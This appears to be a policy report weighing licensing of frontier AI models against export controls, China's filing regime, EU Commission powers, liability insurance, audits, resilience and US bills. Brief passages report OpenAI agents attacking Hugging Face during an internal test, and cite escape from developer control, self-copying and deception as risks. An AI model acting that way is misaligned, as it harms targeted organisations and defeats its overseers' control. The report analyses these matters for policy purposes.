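The Commerce Department had once written a more conventional licensing rule for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allies that met security conditions. Open-weight models were exempt.

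In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. In June 2026, Reddie and Mayer Brown wrote that the department had chosen not to enforce the control on weights.

This rule had a published threshold and a defined item, a file of model weights, so it was clear what counted as an export. It would have applied if Anthropic had copied a large enough model's weights to a data centre in a country without an exception, but it wouldn't have restricted a customer there who used the model on American servers. It therefore addressed theft and foreign possession but not misuse through ordinary access, which seems to have been the concern in June. The department could still publish a control that covers both. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them,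 they could add these to an existing category for emerging technologies, so that every developer would know what is controlled.

### China's filing system

China has required permission for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. Any company that offers the mainland Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator tests the service and can withhold acceptance, although a filing normally means giving officials information. The company can't lawfully launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

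The company first assesses its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there check the documents and test the model with their own questions before the national office decides. A company that builds a product on a model that has already passed completes a simpler registration.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the company must test, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely keeps its approach. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services such as medical advice. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

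The company also tests whether the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, including questions about Chinese politics and history. Reviewers examine a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

These tests are more exact than anything in the American episode, but they allow many failures. A model that gave unacceptable answers 8 per cent of the time would still pass the 1,000-question test about 99 times in 100. That failure rate may be acceptable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions that could start an epidemic. The document advises companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers.

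The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so it can process applications in large numbers. It is worse at explaining its decisions. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing had taken months of guesswork and adjustment.

The measures exempt research and internal use, and they don't cover services offered only abroad. So a Chinese developer can train a model with strong hacking abilities and publish its weights for the rest of the world without this permission. The filing system therefore doesn't restrict the Chinese models that ARTEX users favour.

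### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act allows a developer to release a general-purpose model in Europe without the European Commission's approval, but the developer must notify the Commission if the model exceeds the EU's compute threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission starts by asking the developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code if they ask for it.

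The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before requiring any of these measures, it may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

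The Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, and a company can challenge them in the EU's courts. The Act also defines the hazard, at least in words, as "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code report on these risks to the Commission around the time they release a model, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

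This is a power to stop a model rather than a licence. It works best for models that run on the developer's servers, which can be withdrawn immediately, and least well for open-weight models.

### Which powers amount to a licence

| Power | When permission is needed | Harm it is meant to prevent | Whether it is a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | Before any foreign national uses two named models | Foreign military intelligence gaining hacking abilities | Yes, but without published criteria |
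| US request about GPT-5.6 | Never, by law | Apparently misuse for cyberattacks | No, though OpenAI treated it like one |
| US rule on model weights, 2025 | Before the weights go to most countries | Rival countries obtaining the strongest models | Yes, but abandoned before companies had to comply |
| China's filing system | Before a public launch in mainland China | Mainly forbidden or harmful content | Yes, in practice |
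| European Commission's powers | Never | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | No |

Of these regimes, only China's works as a standing licence, and it tests for the least catastrophic harms. The European Commission's powers target the dangers that concern supporters of AI licensing, but it can use them only after a company has decided to release a model. The American order addressed a serious danger and took effect quickly, but it depended on one official's judgement and an untested reading of the law.

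None of the five requires a company to get permission before training a model or using it internally. They would not have required approval for the internal OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face two weeks after Lutnick lifted his order.

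## The costs of licensing and the alternatives to it

The fifth condition for licensing is that no less burdensome policy would work as well. Critics mainly object that licences protect established companies, delay useful products, fail to reach open-weight and foreign models, and leave the most powerful AI in very few hands.

### Protection for established companies

A licence makes a market harder to enter, and the companies already in it have the lawyers and contacts to get one. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, described the lobbying for AI licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that should restrain it. They argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the best models, and that these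 companies could then dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

Some of the people asking for licences ran leading companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a request similar to Sam Altman's. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay for the research group fast.ai, Jeremy Howard (2023) warns that a board deciding who may build the best models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

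Fixed costs are a greater burden on small companies. A fee of $20 million a year is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 4 per cent for one that earns $500 million. But the fee is well below the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would seldom be the reason a company didn't develop frontier models. It would be a bigger obstacle for a university or non-profit that wanted to release an open-weight model.

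AI companies' lobbying only partly fits the charge of capture. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which required safety plans but no licence. That year Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Although interviews record opinions and can't measure influence, these interviews and OpenAI's lobbying suggest that a captured authority would be more likely to approve its licensees' models too easily than to shut out their rivals.

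Regulatory capture has happened in other licensed industries. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Capture is also a risk with the alternatives to licensing, since a company can influence an auditor it pays at least as easily as it can influence a government inspector.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing is impossible to enforce, because the cost of training a given model keeps falling and malicious developers won't apply. This is in tension with their worry about competition, since a licence that anyone can ignore won't shut out rivals. But both objections can be partly right, because licensing would delay law-abiding start-ups without stopping criminal groups.

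### Delay and the record of nuclear power

Critics of licensing often point to the decline of reactor building in the United States. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered no more for about 30 years. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting", the steady tightening of safety rules, and estimated in 1990 that it had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. When the rules changed during construction, builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

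Other research attributes less of the increase to regulation. A 2020 study of five decades of American plants, by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that soft costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. But safety rules are one reason a site needs more supervisors and paperwork, so some of the soft costs also come from regulation.

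Utilities had other reasons to stop ordering reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. The cancelled orders all came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that its construction costs had fallen over several decades while it repeatedly built similar designs.

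The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia help to separate the effects of licensing from other causes of delay and cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took almost four years to grant the licence, in February 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Most of the overrun came after the licence was granted, from unfinished designs, faulty prefabricated parts and the bankruptcy of the reactors' designer, Westinghouse.

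Licensing raised the cost of American reactors, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for the industry's whole decline. Changing the rules halfway through a project did the most avoidable damage. An AI authority could reduce that danger by settling its main requirements before training begins, although it would sometimes have to add a requirement when tests revealed a new ability.

Time matters more for AI, because a reactor may run for 60 years while a frontier model can lose its lead within months. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than:

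p = B × t ÷ L

B is the yearly benefit of the model, t is the delay in years and L is the cost of the disaster. With the earlier invented figures of $10 billion a year in benefits and $1 trillion for a disaster, a 30-day review has to lower the chance of disaster by about 0.08 percentage points, and an 18-month review by 1.5 percentage points. The formula overstates the loss somewhat, because customers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

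### How long a refusal would keep an ability scarce

An American authority can refuse a licence to an American company, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a similar model. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June (CAISI, 2026), four days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

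Researchers estimate the value of a refusal from how far open models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared only hacking ability and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The newest estimate for hacking, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

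| Estimate | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the difference. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes both organizations for testing models with simple software instead of the coding tools the models were trained to use.

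Suppose an authority refuses a licence on the day a company planned to release its model. If foreign developers keep their present pace, an open model will have the same ability four to eight months later. If the authority instead begins a 30-day review that day, open models will catch up three to seven months after its decision. With an 18-month review, they would catch up ten to fourteen months before the decision.

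The true period could be longer, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. UK AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. A joint British and American test in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models. But the period would be shorter if somebody stole the refused model's weights.

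A few months' delay could be useful if defenders used the time well. If security teams with early access to the model repaired a tenth of the remaining weak networks each month, they would repair 34 per cent of the weak networks in four months and 57 per cent in eight. Most of that benefit disappears if the refusal also bars the security teams from using the model, as the June order did.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can help in the short run. In 2023 they thought licensing might delay the spread of advanced AI by a few years at most. By 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they had cut that estimate to a few months. If a government wants a longer delay, they expect it to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable models through their developers' servers, and perhaps even the movement of researchers.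 A legislature could stop after restricting open-weight models, but it would have to accept a short delay.

Foreign developers may also have their own reasons to be careful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The restriction didn't last long, since Epoch AI was listing the model as the leading open-weight model by mid-October. A lasting limit would need an agreement with China.

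### Concentrating power in approved companies

Howard's main objection is that licensing would give people inside the licensed companies an advantage over the public. He argues that a general-purpose model can't be made safe for every use, so a licensing authority would let the public have only a restricted service. Employees would still have access to the full model and could use it to build better ones, which would widen their advantage. Governments and criminals would then have a strong reason to infiltrate the companies or steal the weights.

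This concentration already exists without licensing. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, and OpenAI chose who could use its strongest hacking tools. So Howard's argument also supports supervising what companies do with their models internally.

Licensing creates a new risk that officials could favour companies that please them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an example of worrying control. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the June restrictions risk strengthening a few companies and agencies while the weaknesses in computer networks remain. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce favouritism, but they would not reduce the dependence on a few suppliers, which matters because a flaw in one model affects every product that runs on it, and there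 could be thousands.

Wider access also helps some defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Howard's hope that many defenders will outdo a few attackers is more convincing for software companies, which can repair their products quickly, than for hospitals.

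### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if nobody proves it was careless. American nuclear law combines a form of this with compulsory insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which has three layers:

1. The operator of each large reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent for legal costs. They pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.
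3. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

These limits have applied since the start of 2024. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two layers come to:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion × 1.05 ≈ $16.3 billion

Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, about four times what the American nuclear liability scheme provides. Europe's Paris Convention provides less than the American scheme. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the convention's minimum layers of coverage as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

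In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar scheme for developers of frontier models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have caused them. Liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault, only the developer would be liable, and it would pay no more than a fixed sum.

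Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap on liability would not necessarily encourage recklessness. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure up to it, so that victims would receive more than they would from a bankrupt company. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic is worth before any catastrophe, would make developers more careful.

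Insurance also turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the company has to pay now. Trout argues that this matters because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. He expects insurers to inspect companies, model possible accidents and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. One insurer owned by the nuclear utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

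In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw different lessons from nuclear law. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its own security was inadequate, and they think AI developers should likewise be liable for misuse of their models. They also want developers to document how they weighed risks, with certification by a federal body. As a warning, they cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where officials and companies followed procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

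Their proposal could begin to work before Congress acts, because American courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owners negligent for not having a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer that ignored NIST's risk management framework might lose in the same way. The victim would still have to show that the omission caused the harm.

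The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy with only a handful of companies. Ten AI developers would each have to contribute about $1.6 billion to match the American reactor fund, and one AI disaster could ruin several of them at once. Insurers also lack good estimates of the risk. If the chance of a $16 billion loss is between 0.1 and 5 per cent a year, the expected annual payout ranges from $16 million to $800 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

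If the law forbids release without insurance and no insurer will offer it, then insurers, who answer to their shareholders rather than the public, have in effect refused a licence. Trout doesn't present insurance as a full substitute for regulation, and the American nuclear industry has both, since a reactor must be insured to keep its licence.

### Compulsory audits

Audits need fewer officials than licensing does. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, because they let the government check companies' claims without greatly enlarging its staff. Ho (2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns against adopting heavy regulation before checking whether it is technically and institutionally feasible.

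An audit is useful only if the auditor can report bad news without losing the client. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

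An AI law could copy those payment rules, which would be much better than letting a developer choose its evaluators. The second measurement would be harder to copy, because competent testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a technician can sample a chimney again. Auditors can more reliably check whether a company kept its promises, such as a promise to restrict access to the model's weights.

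### Strengthening society's defences

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to licensing, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, repaired flaws faster and paid people who reported them, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that search for vulnerabilities much faster than any human have been freely available for years and have mostly been used for defence.

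For AI, the two authors want the government to pay for such testing at schools, hospitals, power companies and small agencies. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. Howard would also require disclosure of any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and, in some cases, safety checks beforehand. These measures protect people regardless of which country a model comes from.

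Resilience measures also depend on more organizations than licensing, which needs one capable agency. Congress must fund them, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities must act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has a poor record on resilience, and that the first computer worms did great damage before defences improved.

New evidence suggests that software repairs alone may be too slow. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. To prevent this, developers would have to deliver fixes as soon as they publish them. Hospitals often can't install updates that quickly, because a faulty one might stop equipment that patients depend on. Defenses against biological threats take even longer, since even a fast vaccine takes months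 to produce.

### The tools applied to one dangerous model

Suppose an American company finishes a model that can take over most hospital networks. Government testers have confirmed the ability, but nobody has used it in an attack. The company wants to sell access through its own servers.

| Tool | What it can do before an attack | What it needs | Effect on an equal foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
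| Licence | Refuse release, or allow it only to vetted defenders | Good tests and a prompt decision | None without foreign cooperation |
| Liability and insurance | Make release expensive, or prevent it if no insurer will cover it | A defined event and insurers able to judge the risk | Little, if the developer has no American assets |
| Compulsory audit | Expose weak safeguards | Access, independence and consequences for failure | None unless the developer submits to it |
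| Stronger defences | Repair the hospitals' networks | Money, staff and time | The same protection |

Liability without insurance is weakest here, because no victim has a claim yet and the company may believe that none ever will. Compulsory insurance would give the company a reason to act now, but insurers would partly have to guess the premium. An auditor could report that the safeguards fail against a patient attacker, but if the law required only an audit, the company could still open the service to everyone the next day.

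A licensing authority could require the company to offer its model only to hospitals, software makers and security firms at first. An open model would probably match it four to eight months later. Hospitals without the money or staff to repair their networks would be almost as exposed by then as they were at the start. If the company were Chinese and published the weights immediately, hospitals would have to start repairs when attackers already had the model.

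## Whether a licensing law could be passed and upheld

The sixth condition is that a legislature must pass a licensing law and the courts must uphold it. So far, American legislatures have chosen lighter forms of regulation.

### What the states have passed

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get permission. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that the three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

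California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also protects AI company employees who report dangers, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's main duties for large developers begin a year later. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition* reports that these duties include an annual audit of a developer's measures to stop users from creating biological weapons or hacking tools.

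State legislators became more cautious after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have exposed developers to lawsuits over unsafe models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes broad agreement emerging among states and countries, but warns that they still disagree on definitions and scope, issues that have often held up legislation.

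### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed to go further than the states have. Their proposals differ most in who could stop a model and what that person would have to show first.

Two bills would require approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems.

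Under the Sanders bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could also lose its charter and have to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Penalties this severe require a clear definition of superintelligence. An early summary of the bill covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. About 30 public models had exceeded that threshold by April 2025.

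The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, comes close to requiring a licence. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing or substantially changing it. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. American drug law had the same weakness in 1960, when the maker of thalidomide applied to sell the drug.

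The other proposals let a model go ahead unless somebody intervenes. Under the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would license the independent organizations that assess developers, rather than the developers themselves. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties would vary with their size.

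The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test.

Anthropic's draft bill sets the most demanding test for government action. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, which The New Republic's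 *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. California's definition determines which risks a company must write about, whereas the thresholds in Anthropic's bill would limit when the government may act. Dario Amodei's later principles are stricter on developers because they would let the government block a model without going to a judge.

Senator Maria Cantwell's AI safety framework leaves the means of enforcement to later discussions, an aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

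| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Nothing before release, since the developer needs approval | No release |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same, and superintelligence is illegal in any case | No deployment |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Dangerous abilities found in a review | Release after the deadline |
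| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Work continues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | System keeps running |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above the casualty or damage limit | Release or use continues |
| Cantwell's framework | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

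Suppose government testers find that a new model can take over a well-defended company network, as GPT-6 Astra did in Britain, but nobody has used it in an attack. The regulator under the MONITOR Act could withhold approval. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to convince a judge that someone was likely to use the model soon and that the damage would exceed $1 billion. A cyberattack can do that much damage, as NotPetya did, but a laboratory test shows only what the model can do, so the judge might reasonably rule against the government.

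### The votes

Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The next House and Senate will be friendlier to its sponsors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives the Democrats' majorities after the November elections as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

Democratic votes alone would be enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes 60 votes, so supporters would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Supporters would then need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, as well as every Democrat. At least five House Republicans have backed one of the proposals for frontier AI, but most of those proposals are much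 weaker than a licensing requirement.

Some Republican senators might accept more. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require developers to submit information about frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account, says the department could nationalize a model it considered too dangerous. But Hawley's support for the bill does not show that ten other Republican senators would defy a president of their own party.

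Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten presidential vetoes. Its only override in Trump's first term came in January 2021, on the annual defence bill. Supporters of AI legislation could try attaching it to a defence bill, as members of both parties are already trying to do this year with limits on chip exports. A whole licensing system would be much harder to attach, because several committees would claim the right to write it. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

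Trump is likely, but not certain, to veto a licensing law. WLRN reports that in September, after several AI executives called for a slowdown, he described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". But in June his Commerce Department had required an export licence for two models. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes the administration's current approach. Trump may object less to controlling AI companies than to Congress telling him how to do it.

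For now he prefers the voluntary accord he signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, though AP reports that the accord could lead to future regulation. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. If they comply, opponents of a law can argue that the accord works. The government can't penalize developers under the accord, so noncompliance would strengthen the case for a statute.

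Even if Congress overrode a veto, officials appointed by Trump would administer the law until January 2029. They could leave posts empty, delay the rules or approve every application. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but it can't evaluate models itself.

### Whether a federal law should override the states

The White House wants Congress to override (or "preempt") state AI laws. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in 2025, and Republican leaders later dropped a second from the defence bill. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, the White House repeated the request in its March 2026 legislative framework.

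Supporters of preemption say that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any federal framework should replace state laws with a single standard. Commonplace replies that states regulate businesses less than the number of bills suggests. The White House's AI adviser cited about 1,200 state bills in a year, but of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Republican states pass such laws too, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts eight states under full Republican control that regulated companion chatbots or similar products this year.

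The case for a single national rule is stronger for licences than for disclosure. A developer can send different reports to three states fairly cheaply but, as an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation observes, can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each. If California and New York both had to approve a training run, either could stop a model meant for the whole country. Nuclear law dealt with this problem by giving the federal government sole control of radiation safety at reactors. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that arrangement but let California refuse new nuclear plants for economic reasons.

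Many supporters of strict rules distrust the exchange of state preemption for federal standards. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations urged senators to set binding federal standards and let states go beyond them. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. OpenAI, by contrast, wants Congress to copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, a plan Khan calls "reverse federalism".

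The Democrats' bills have moved away from a bargain with the White House. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would also leave stronger state laws in place. These choices please the Democrats' allies but give up the concession most likely to win Trump's signature. A bill that overrode state rules only on frontier models, in return for a federal licence, might attract both sides, but no leading proposal offers this.

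### Companies, voters and China

The largest AI companies now ask for some regulation, but each asks for a kind it could accept. OpenAI's version leaves out licences, and Anthropic's draft bill makes it hard to block a model. Built In reports that several prominent companies have also formed political committees to elect candidates who could block or reshape AI bills. One network, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The companies are divided, but none of the large ones is campaigning for a law as strict as the MONITOR Act.

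Voters are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said it was developing too fast. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but that question combines two subjects. Landes reports that voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Someone who opposes a data centre next door may have no opinion on who should approve a model. The polls show that legislators can vote for regulation fairly safely, but not that voters are demanding licences.

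Opponents also argue that regulation would help China. Frazier, a law scholar who testified to a House subcommittee in 2025, warned that state laws could stall American AI while adversaries press ahead. How strong this argument is depends on what the licence covers and how long it takes. If the best open models, most of them Chinese, are four to eight months behind the leading models, a 30-day review before release would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead in the market, though the developer could keep using the model for research during the review. Requiring a licence to train a model or use it internally would slow research and so reduce the lead further. Supporters reply that a training licence could also protect the lead by requiring better security against theft.

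### Whether a model is speech

A company that objected to a licensing law would probably sue under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a case might go. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI, but the paper takes the objections seriously.

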